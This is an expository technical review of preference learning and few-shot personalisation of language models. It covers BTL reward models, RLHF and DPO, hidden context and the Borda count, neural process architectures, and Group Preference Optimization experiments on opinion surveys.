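# Adapting language models and reward models to new users from a few choices, using neural processes

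## Learning from preferences, and why one reward function fails a mixed population

Few-shot personalisation adapts a language model to a new user from a few choices the user has made between pairs of answers. Since 2023, researchers have attempted this with neural processes, networks that learn from many small prediction problems how to predict a new function from a few observed points. Their methods keep most of the standard procedure for training language models on human preferences, but drop its assumption that a single scoring function can represent every user. How that assumption fails, and by how much, follows from the mathematics of the standard procedure.

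### From choices to a reward

A language model continues a text prompt *x* with a response *y*, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the response gives the probability of the whole response, π(*y* | *x*). Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for picking actions.

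A reward model is a network that gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*), meant to reflect how much people prefer it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built theirs from the language model itself. A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, and the last token's vector after the final layer can serve as a summary of the prompt and response together, called an embedding. A reward model multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the products to get the score.

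The data for training it are choices. People turn out to be bad at giving answers consistent marks on an absolute scale, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments, so researchers ask which response is better. One choice consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. To connect choices with rewards, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

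$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability that a user prefers the first response is the logistic function σ of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the response the user chose and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the one they rejected.

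The formula allows for inconsistent choices, which are common. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the BTL model, fitted to everybody's choices at once, treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward, even when people disagree because they want different things.

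### From a reward to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn a high reward. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under π<sub>ref</sub>, then averages this over responses from the new policy.

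The number β sets the price of departure. One can see what it does from the exact solution of the objective, in which π(*y* | *x*) is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, training multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A low β therefore turns small errors in the reward into large changes of behaviour. The penalty also keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model learned its scores, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. (Some authors write the penalty with 1/β instead, and then a larger β means a looser hold.)

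Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term is intractable to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a choice, and the BTL model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the objective of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

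$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference policy. It makes the largest updates on choices that the current policy ranks wrongly. The quantity β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) acts as an implicit reward, so one can evaluate a DPO-trained policy on choices the same way as a reward model.

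Both routes change the weights of a very large network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of weights to train by freezing each weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and learning only a correction to it, *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, a correction of rank 4 has about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. The saved file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions sharing one base model would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Storing a separate correction for every user is therefore feasible, but each one still has to be trained.

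### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single reward function learns when the people who made the choices differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the choices but doesn't appear in the data, such as the user's identity, instructions that varied between raters, or a rater's mood.

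Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training suppresses the information, which seriously harms the few who need it. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 20% of users gain 10 units from seeing the information and 80% lose 1, showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but only one user in five would choose to see it.

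The Borda count, a voting rule, scores each option by the average probability that a randomly drawn user prefers it to another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a BTL reward fitted to mixed users ranks options exactly by this count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value on any option.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for why this result holds. At the minimum of the loss, a slight change to one option's reward doesn't reduce the loss. This means that the average win probability the fitted model predicts for the option equals the option's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Because the predicted average rises with the reward, options with higher Borda counts also have higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace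 the equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The 2023 contribution was to apply it to hidden context in RLHF.

DPO's implicit reward follows the same ranking, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They give an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users love long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third love short ones, with the rewards reversed, and a third mildly favour medium (1, against 0 for the others). Short and long each have an average reward of 4/3, and medium has only 1. Under the BTL model, however, medium wins 50.3% of comparisons with either of the other lengths, so it ranks first even though nobody strongly wants it.

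The ranking can also depend on which responses the data happen to include. In another of their examples, with two equal groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes infinite data.

Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that split them, which has some merit when a model must give everyone the same reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they prove that Borda and average utility agree when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Borda's known failures: it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head, and it can smooth away rare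 but important preferences. A more basic problem is that anonymous choices lack the information a better rule would need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices, however many there are, because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

### Measuring disagreement without resolving it

Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible rewards in place of a single score. In the simpler version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response, and the probability that users prefer *a* to *b* becomes

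$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response on which people, or criteria, disagree. For a whole dataset one can compute *r*², the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves account for. The rest comes from hidden context.

The test used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the network was not given this information. The model's *r*² was 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 on both combined, so the method had detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A second version of the method scored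 each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread, which cut that to 13% and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements only from 68% to 66%.

None of this shows what a particular user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of some users who like detailed answers and others who like concise ones. A wide spread on the detailed answer shows that opinions differ, but the model returns the same mean and spread for every user, whichever kind of answer they prefer. To do better, it needs some information about the user as an input.

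### How much a single reward function must miss

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) presents NP-BTL, the neural-process reward model that is the central method in this line of work. The paper defines a pair of responses as conflicting when two kinds of user choose differently between them. The conflict rate *c* is the share of conflicting pairs in a dataset.

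A ceiling follows at once. Take two groups of equal size whose members always choose the response with the higher reward by their own lights. On the pairs where the groups agree, a fraction 1 − *c* of the total, one reward function can predict everyone correctly. On a conflicting pair it must put one response above the other, and whichever it picks, half of the users choose the opposite. The best achievable accuracy is therefore

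$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

As long as the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, a larger network or dataset cannot raise this ceiling. It is 75% at *c* = 0.5 and 50% at *c* = 1, which is no better than chance.

Kobalczyk and colleagues observed both values. In their synthetic test, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. All users prefer larger numbers up to 0.5, but above that, half still prefer larger numbers and the rest prefer smaller ones. The groups conflict whenever both numbers in a pair are above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. They also conflict on half of the pairs with one number on each side of 0.5, and such pairs come up half the time. The groups therefore conflict on half of all pairs (*c* = 0.5), and the ordinary reward models scored about 75%. In a second test, simulated users chose by helpfulness or by honesty, and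 the researchers kept only the conflicting pairs. An ordinary BTL model trained on the mixture averaged 50%.

That second figure results from the filtering and does not measure how badly ordinary reward models serve real people. Helpful answers also tend to be honest. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, only about a quarter of pairs conflict, and a single reward function can reach 87.5%. The most personalisation can add in this setting is *c*/2, or 12.5 percentage points in this example.

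Overall accuracy can also hide which users the errors affect. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of users and disagree on every pair, a reward function that always sides with the majority is 80% accurate overall but wrong about every choice the minority makes.

### The task

Getting past the ceiling requires evidence about the individual user, which is usually scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a public collection of people's rated conversations with language models. Researchers therefore split each user's choices into a context set, a handful of choices that the model receives, and a target set, which it must predict. Accuracy is the share of target choices in which the model gives the higher reward to the response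 the user picked.

Kobalczyk and colleagues divide the task into two parts. Given a context set from a new user, the model must estimate the probability that this user prefers one response to the other in any new pair. For any new prompt, it must also generate responses that this user would prefer.

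## Neural processes, 2018 to 2022: predicting a new function from a few points

Predicting a user's other choices from a few known ones is a case of estimating an unknown function from its values at a few points. A classic tool for this is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, and the correlation is usually stronger when the inputs are closer. Given some observed values, Bayes' rule gives a prediction at every other input, along with a measure of its uncertainty.

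Gaussian processes need little data, but someone has to choose the kernel, which is hard for complicated functions. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of points, so doubling the points multiplies the work by eight. An ordinary neural network needs no kernel and takes little computation to run, but it fits one function at a time and requires many examples of it. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) aimed to combine the two by building a network that could infer a new function from a few points, as a Gaussian process does, in a single pass. The computation would grow only in proportion to the number of points.

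### From points to predictions in one pass

A conditional neural process receives a context set of *n* observed pairs (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) and a new input *x*<sub>\*</sub>. It computes

$$r_i = h(x_i, y_i), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad (\mu_*, \sigma_*) = g(x_*, r)$$

The encoder *h* is a neural network that turns each pair into a vector, called its code here. The model averages the codes into one vector *r*. A second network, the decoder *g*, takes *r* and the new input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the unknown value. For classification, it outputs the probability of each class. In the experiments with curves, the encoder had three layers and produced codes of 128 numbers, and the decoder had five layers.

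A small example with a hand-picked encoder and decoder shows how an average of codes can identify a function. Suppose all the functions are straight lines through the origin with unknown slopes, observed with some noise. Let the encoder be *h*(*x*, *y*) = (*xy*, *x*²), and let the decoder divide the first number in the average code *r* by the second to get a slope, then multiply that slope by *x*<sub>\*</sub>. The points (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 3) have the codes (2, 1), (4, 4) and (3, 1), which average to (3, 2). The slope is therefore 1.5, and the prediction at *x*<sub>\*</sub> = 4 is 6. Least-squares regression would fit the same line, but the model computes it without running any optimisation.

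Now add a fourth point, (1, 5), whose code is (5, 1). Its weight in the average is 1/4, and the three older points share the remaining 3/4:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(3, 2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(5, 1) = (3.5,\; 1.75)$$

The slope rises to 2 and the prediction to 8. In general, a new point moves the average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way to the new point's code. The model has to store only the old average and *n*, so it can take in points one at a time without revisiting earlier ones. All points have equal weight in the average, but the point at *x* = 2 counts four times as much towards the slope as a point at *x* = 1, because the encoder gave it larger numbers. A real conditional neural process learns both functions, and its codes are rarely so easy to interpret.

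### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Addition gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the context points cannot change the prediction. It also works for any number of points, and the decoder always receives a vector of the same length. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, had proved a theorem that makes this design look more general than it may seem. If the elements of a set come from a countable collection, a function of the set ignores their order if and only if one can write it as

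$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big)$$

Here φ corresponds to the encoder and ρ to the decoder. In one test, networks of this form learned to add up sets of at most ten digits. They then did much better on sets of up to 100 digits than recurrent networks, which read the digits as a sequence.

The theorem allows highly discontinuous functions φ, which no neural network can implement. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) required φ and ρ to be continuous and found that the code then needs at least *M* dimensions to represent every continuous function of sets of up to *M* real numbers. Even representing just the maximum of *M* numbers requires that many. A code of 128 numbers is well above this minimum for a few points, though context points that are themselves long vectors may need a longer code.

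Replacing the sum with an average also loses the number of points, *n*. Duplicating every point in the context set changes neither the average nor the predicted uncertainty. Ten noisy measurements that agree at the same input should give more confidence than one, but the decoder cannot distinguish the two cases unless it receives *n* along with the average.

### Training on many small problems

The training data consist of many functions, each with some observed points. At each step, the procedure draws a function *f*, picks a random number *N*, and uses *N* of the function's points as the context set. The model must then predict the function's values, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

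$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{N}\Big[\sum_{i}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, C_N)\Big]$$

where *C*<sub>N</sub> is the context set. Garnelo and colleagues included the context points among the targets, so the model also had to reproduce the values it had received.

This teaches adaptation because the correct value at a given input differs from one function to the next, so the network cannot store it in its weights. To lower the loss, the encoder must extract whatever distinguishes the current function from the others, and the decoder must use it. Varying *N* also trains the model to make less certain predictions from one point than from fifty.

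*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) describes this pattern as learning at two levels. At the inner level, a system learns one new task from a "support set", which corresponds to the context set, and is tested on a "query set", which corresponds to the target set. At the outer level, it gets better at this inner learning over many tasks. In a neural process, the inner level is a pass through the network with its weights frozen. This is called amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and each new function then needs little. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, 2022) describes the result as a learned map from data sets to predictions. The network takes the few points as input and does not train on them, so even a large network can use them without the overfitting that would normally follow.

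The training functions take over the kernel's role. Garnelo and colleagues treated images as functions from a pixel's position to its brightness or colour. They trained a model on handwritten digits, then gave it a single black pixel from the edge of an image. Such a pixel reveals almost nothing about the digit, and the model predicted roughly the average of all the digits in the data. More pixels brought the prediction closer to the actual digit. Choosing each new pixel where the model's predicted variance was highest worked better than choosing at random, so the variance evidently helped identify the more informative pixels.

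On photographs of faces, the learned prior helped most when data were scarce. With 10 random pixels as context, the neural process had a mean squared error of 0.039, against 0.247 for a Gaussian process and 0.215 for a nearest-neighbour method. With 1,000 pixels, the Gaussian process did better, with an error of 0.001 against 0.009 for the neural process, which still had to summarise all the pixels in one average. The neural process's simplicity also reduced its accuracy in a test on handwritten characters that were not in its training data. Given one labelled example of each of five characters, it classified new images with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for a method that compares each new image with every labelled one.

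### A distribution over whole functions

A conditional neural process predicts each target separately, given the context. If it is completing an image of a digit and the visible pixels fit both a 3 and an 8, its best prediction is a blurred mixture of the two. Sampling from that prediction won't produce a clean 3 or a clean 8, because each pixel is sampled independently.

Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, added a random vector *z* to fix this. In their latent version, the average code determines the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over *z*. The model draws *z* once and uses it to decode every target. *The Neural Process Family* (2022), a survey, explains that each sample of *z* corresponds to one function. With one context point, Garnelo and colleagues' sampled curves differed widely from one another except near that point, and they came to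 resemble the true curve as more points were added.

Training this version directly would require the probability of the targets averaged over all possible values of *z*, which is intractable. Researchers instead maximise a quantity that is never larger than its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(y_T \mid x_T, C) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid C,T)}\Big[\sum_{i\in T}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C,T)\,\|\,q(z\mid C)\big)$$

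*C* is the context set, *T* is the target set, and *q* is the distribution over *z* that the encoder produces from a given set of points. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the targets from a *z* based on both context and targets. Training on this term alone would let the encoder store the target values in *z*. The second term discourages this by penalizing any difference between the distribution based on both sets and the one based on the context alone. It also pulls the context-only distribution towards the one that uses the targets as well, which matters because only the context is available after training. If both are normal distributions in one dimension with standard deviation 1, and their means differ by 1, the penalty is 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm).

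Strictly, the last distribution should be the exact posterior over *z* given the context, but that is intractable, so Garnelo and colleagues used the encoder's estimate instead. *Attentive Neural Processes* (Kim, Mnih and colleagues, 2019) defines the model's prior as the encoder's estimate, so the inequality holds exactly for that model.

The bound can be high even when *z* contains nothing useful. Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, point out that training can leave *z* unused if the decoder is powerful enough. The second term is then zero, because its two distributions are the same. The latent reward models proposed for language models from 2024 onwards use the same objective and have the same problem.

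### Underfitting and attention

Both versions often fail to fit the points they are given, which is a more basic weakness. Kim and colleagues found that fully trained models predicted inaccurate values at the context points and overestimated the variance there. When they supplied the top half of a photograph of a face, the model produced a coherent whole face but reproduced the top half imperfectly.

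They suspected the average. It gives every code the same weight regardless of the input in question. That does no harm for straight lines through the origin, where one slope describes the whole function, but on a wiggly curve the nearby points tell far more than the distant ones. Their remedy, attention, calculates a separate average for each new input:

$$r_* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x_*)\, r_i, \qquad w_i(x_*) = \frac{\exp\big(q(x_*)\cdot k(x_i)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(q(x_*)\cdot k(x_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

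In this formula, *q* and *k* are learned functions that turn inputs into vectors of length *d*. A context point gets a large weight if its vector aligns with the new input's vector. The weights add up to 1, and setting them all to 1/*n* gives back the plain average. The order of the context points still has no effect. For the random vector *z*, Kim and colleagues kept the average, because *z* is meant to describe the function as a whole.

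Attention quickly reduced the error at the context points. Longer codes in the original model also helped, but only up to a limit, and the best attentive version reached a lower error in a tenth of the training time. The attention weights had to be learned, because a version that weighted points by a fixed formula for distance underfitted much as the plain average did. The full attentive model compares context points with one another and with every target, so its computation grows as *n*(*n* + *m*) for *n* context points and *m* targets, instead of *n* + *m* as in the original model. With ten context points and 100 targets, that is 1,100 units of computation instead of 110.

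### Transformer neural processes

Nguyen and Grover replaced the whole architecture with a transformer, the network behind modern language models, which is largely a stack of attention layers. Language models add each token's position to the input because word order matters. Nguyen and Grover removed the positions and joined each *x* and *y* into a single token, so that the order of the context points doesn't matter.

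Their main version predicts the targets one after another, using earlier target values to predict later ones. During training the network processes all of them at once, so the design has to stop it from reading a value it is supposed to predict. Each target therefore appears twice: once with its true value, for use in predicting later targets, and once with a zero in place of the value, for making the prediction itself. A mask then sets some of the attention weights to zero, according to three rules:

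- A context point can draw only on context points.
- A target with its true value can draw on the context, on earlier targets with their values, and on itself.
- A target with a zero in place of its value can draw on the context and on earlier targets with their values.

With two context points and three targets, the prediction for the third target during training uses both context points and the true values of the first two targets, but not the third target's own value. After training, the model uses its own predictions for the earlier targets instead of their true values. The result can depend on the order of the targets, so Nguyen and Grover average over random orders to reduce this dependence.

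They also built two versions that predict all the targets together. The "diagonal" version treats the targets as independent given the context, as a conditional neural process does, while the "non-diagonal" version also predicts their correlations. Neither needs the second copy of the targets. Group Preference Optimization, the 2023 method that first brought this line of work to language models, uses a transformer module of this kind.

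Nguyen and Grover trained the models on smooth random curves, then tested them on new curves of the same kind and on periodic curves, which were not in the training data. Higher log-likelihood means better predictions. The times are for 1,000 batches of 16 functions.

| Model | Log-likelihood, familiar kind of curve | Log-likelihood, periodic curves | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 0.26 | −1.40 | 0.8 s |
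| Latent neural process | 0.27 | −1.15 | 1.2 s |
| Latent with attention | 0.81 | −5.02 | 2.2 s |
| Transformer, diagonal | 1.39 | −3.53 | 2.8 s |
| Transformer, non-diagonal | 1.46 | −4.13 | 4.1 s |
| Transformer, one target at a time | 1.63 | −2.26 | 337 s |

The diagonal transformer had only about 3% more parameters than the conditional neural process, so size doesn't explain the gains on familiar curves. Most of the improvement also didn't require the slow one-at-a-time predictions. On periodic curves, however, the two oldest models did better than every attentive or transformer model in the table. Nguyen and Grover note that their transformers were still the best at finding the optimum of periodic functions, despite their poor log-likelihoods. But a neural process learns to adapt within the family of functions it trained on, and a closer fit to that family can come with worse predictions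 outside it.

### What a neural process does not guarantee

A Gaussian process derives all its predictions from one probability distribution over functions, so they cannot contradict one another. Neural processes do not guarantee this. A set of predictions can come from a single distribution only if the order of the points does not matter and two other conditions hold, which Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, calls marginalisation consistency and conditioning consistency.

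Marginalisation consistency means that adding another target to the list doesn't alter the predictions for the rest. A conditional neural process satisfies this automatically, since it predicts each target separately. Conditioning consistency means that when the model is given a new value *y*<sub>\*</sub>, its prediction for another value *y*<sub>†</sub> changes exactly as its earlier joint prediction for the two implied. A conditional neural process fails this condition because its joint prediction treats the two values as independent, which implies no change, yet adding the new point to the context set and rerunning the encoder does change the prediction for *y*<sub>†</sub>.

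Young defines the conditioning consistency gap as the size of this change, measured by the KL divergence between the new prediction and the old:

$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y_\dagger \mid x_\dagger,\, C\cup\{(x_*,y_*)\})\;\|\;p(y_\dagger \mid x_\dagger,\, C)\big)$$

The bound on it follows from the arithmetic of averages. A new point moves the average code by 1/(*n* + 1) of the distance to its own code. If no code is longer than *B*<sub>h</sub>, that distance is at most 2*B*<sub>h</sub>. A linear decoder multiplies the shift by at most some factor *B*<sub>W</sub>, and for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². Hence

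$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{2B_W^2B_h^2}{\sigma^2(n+1)^2}$$

Young proved a bound of the same order, 1/*n*², for nonlinear decoders whose output changes at a limited rate as the code changes. Some models reach the 1/*n*² rate, so it is tight. The worst case is a new point that contradicts all the earlier ones. With *B*<sub>W</sub> = *B*<sub>h</sub> = σ = 1 and four context points whose codes are all −1, a fifth point with code +1 moves the average to −0.6, which shifts the prediction by 0.4 standard deviations and gives a gap of 0.08 nats. With 99 earlier points instead of four, the shift would be only 0.02 standard deviations and the gap 0.0002 nats. In Young's simulations, randomly drawn contexts produced gaps well below the bound. Young concludes that the violation is most severe with fewer than ten context points, where people often use these models, and negligible above about fifty.

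The name "consistency gap" can mislead, because a model needs a gap above zero to learn anything from a new point. Even a Gaussian process, which is perfectly consistent, would have a gap above zero. For a conditional neural process, the gap averaged over the values the model itself predicts for *y*<sub>\*</sub> equals the KL divergence between two joint predictions for the same pair of targets. One is made by predicting both targets at once, and the other by predicting the first, adding the result to the context set, and then predicting the second. With a small context set these can differ noticeably, so the answer depends on the procedure as well as the data. Bruinsma uses this one-at-a-time procedure to get correlated predictions from an ordinary conditional neural process without any latent variable, though it takes more computation.

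Predictions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, and Young leaves open how the gap relates to performance on actual tasks. The bound also becomes uninformative for small context sets when small changes in the code can cause large changes in the decoder's output. It doesn't cover latent models, or models with attention, where a new point's weight is no longer fixed at 1/(*n* + 1).

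## Group Preference Optimization, 2023: the first use for language models, measured against fine-tuning for each group

A transformer neural process needs only pairs of inputs and values, so it can be applied to text as well as to curves. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used pieces of text as the inputs and a group's support for them as the values. Each group, which can be any collection of people or a single person, then corresponds to one function. Predicting a new group's opinions from a few known answers is the same kind of task as completing a curve from a few points. The method, GPO for short, takes most of its design from the transformer neural process, whose paper Grover also co-wrote.

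### From survey answers to a reward function

The data came from opinion surveys. Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about climate change, and 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 35% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 5% "not at all". This question yields four points, one for each answer. The input *x* is an embedding of the question and the answer together, and the value *y* is the share of the group that chose that answer, such as 0.40 for "a great deal".

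The embedding is the average of the base language model's vectors for all the tokens in the text. Using only the last token's vector lowered the score from 0.946 to 0.903, where 1 is perfect. Each question and answer becomes a single vector, so a long response takes up no more room in the context set than a short one.

A separate, small transformer with six layers makes the predictions. Its training, which Zhao and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1, goes as follows:

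1. Run the base language model once over every question and answer, and store the embeddings.
2. Pick a training group *g* and a context size *m* at random.
3. Split the group's *n* points at random into *m* context points and *n* − *m* targets, keeping all the answers to a question on the same side.
4. Give the transformer the context points as tokens (*x*, *y*) and the targets as tokens (*x*, 0), and let it predict the missing scores.
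5. Adjust its weights so that the group's true scores become more probable, then return to step 2.

The objective is the log-likelihood from the previous section, with groups in place of curves, except that it leaves out the context points. The algorithm allows any *m* from 1 to *n* − 1, but Zhao and colleagues drew it from 10 to 100 in their experiments. The module was therefore never trained with fewer than ten context points, equivalent to two or three questions with four answers each.

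The predictions for the targets are independent given the context, as in Nguyen and Grover's diagonal version. The mask therefore lets context tokens attend to one another and target tokens attend only to the context. The predictions for the answers to one question affect each other only at the end, when a softmax scales them to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues also tried modelling dependence between targets and saw no noticeable improvement. Dropping the mask and using an ordinary transformer, which reads its tokens in order, lowered the scores from 0.80–0.82 to 0.77–0.78.

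None of this changes the base model's weights. To adapt to a new group, one adds its answers to the context set and runs the module, which then scores any new response and so acts as a reward function for that group. One can sample several responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score, or train the policy on the scores by reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version for choices, in which each context point contains two responses and which one was preferred. To pick the best of *n* sampled responses, this version compares every pair and keeps the response with the most wins, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses.

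### The surveys and the competing methods

The first dataset, OpinionQA, comes from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Zhao and colleagues used 500 questions that groups often disagree on, with answers from 22 US demographic groups, such as Republicans, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. The second, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,554 questions from international surveys. It covers 138 countries, but they used only 14 to save computation.

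The alignment score measures how close a predicted distribution of answers comes to the real one, averaged over questions. The answers in OpinionQA usually have a natural order, so the score for one question is

$$1 - \frac{W(P,\hat{P})}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of answers and *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move. For the climate question above, a prediction of 25% for every answer has a distance of 0.6 and so a score of 0.80. A score that sounds high can thus reflect no knowledge of the group at all. For GlobalOpinionQA, where the answers often have no order, the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities answer by answer.

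The base models were Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat, which Meta had also trained on over a million human preferences. The methods that adapted to a group's answers received 15 samples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2.

| Method | What it receives about the new group | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steered prompt | A description of the group | Nothing |
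| Few-shot prompt | Questions with the group's answers, as text | Nothing |
| Supervised fine-tuning per group | The group's answers, as training data | The language model, again for each group |
| Reward model per group | The group's answers, as training data | A language model with a scoring layer, again for each group |
| In-context fine-tuning | Questions with the group's answers, as text | The language model, once, on the training groups |
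| GPO | The group's answers, paired with embeddings | The small transformer, once, on the training groups |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to produce answers sampled in proportion to how often the group gave them. The per-group reward model learned to predict those frequencies. All three methods that trained a language model used LoRA.

### Results on groups

GPO had the highest average scores on both datasets. On OpinionQA it beat the second-best method, in-context fine-tuning, by an average of 7.1% across the two base models and runs with 40%, 60% and 80% of the groups in training. On GlobalOpinionQA it beat the next best method by 8.4%. In-context fine-tuning came second there with Llama 2 but third with Alpaca, apparently behind supervised fine-tuning for each group.

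GPO's 7.1% lead over the runner-up is larger than it sounds, because the scores fall in a narrow range. With Alpaca's embeddings, GPO scored 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 on OpinionQA as the share of training groups rose. If its overall average was near those values, the runner-up scored about 0.87, and GPO roughly halved the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1.

Prompting predicted the groups' answers poorly. Without any information about the group, Alpaca scored about as well on OpinionQA as a uniform guess, and Llama 2 scored worse, perhaps because its safety training pushes it towards the least harmful answer. Describing the group in the prompt helped somewhat. Listing the group's answers to other questions made the predictions much worse than giving no information, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the list's format was too unlike the models' training text.

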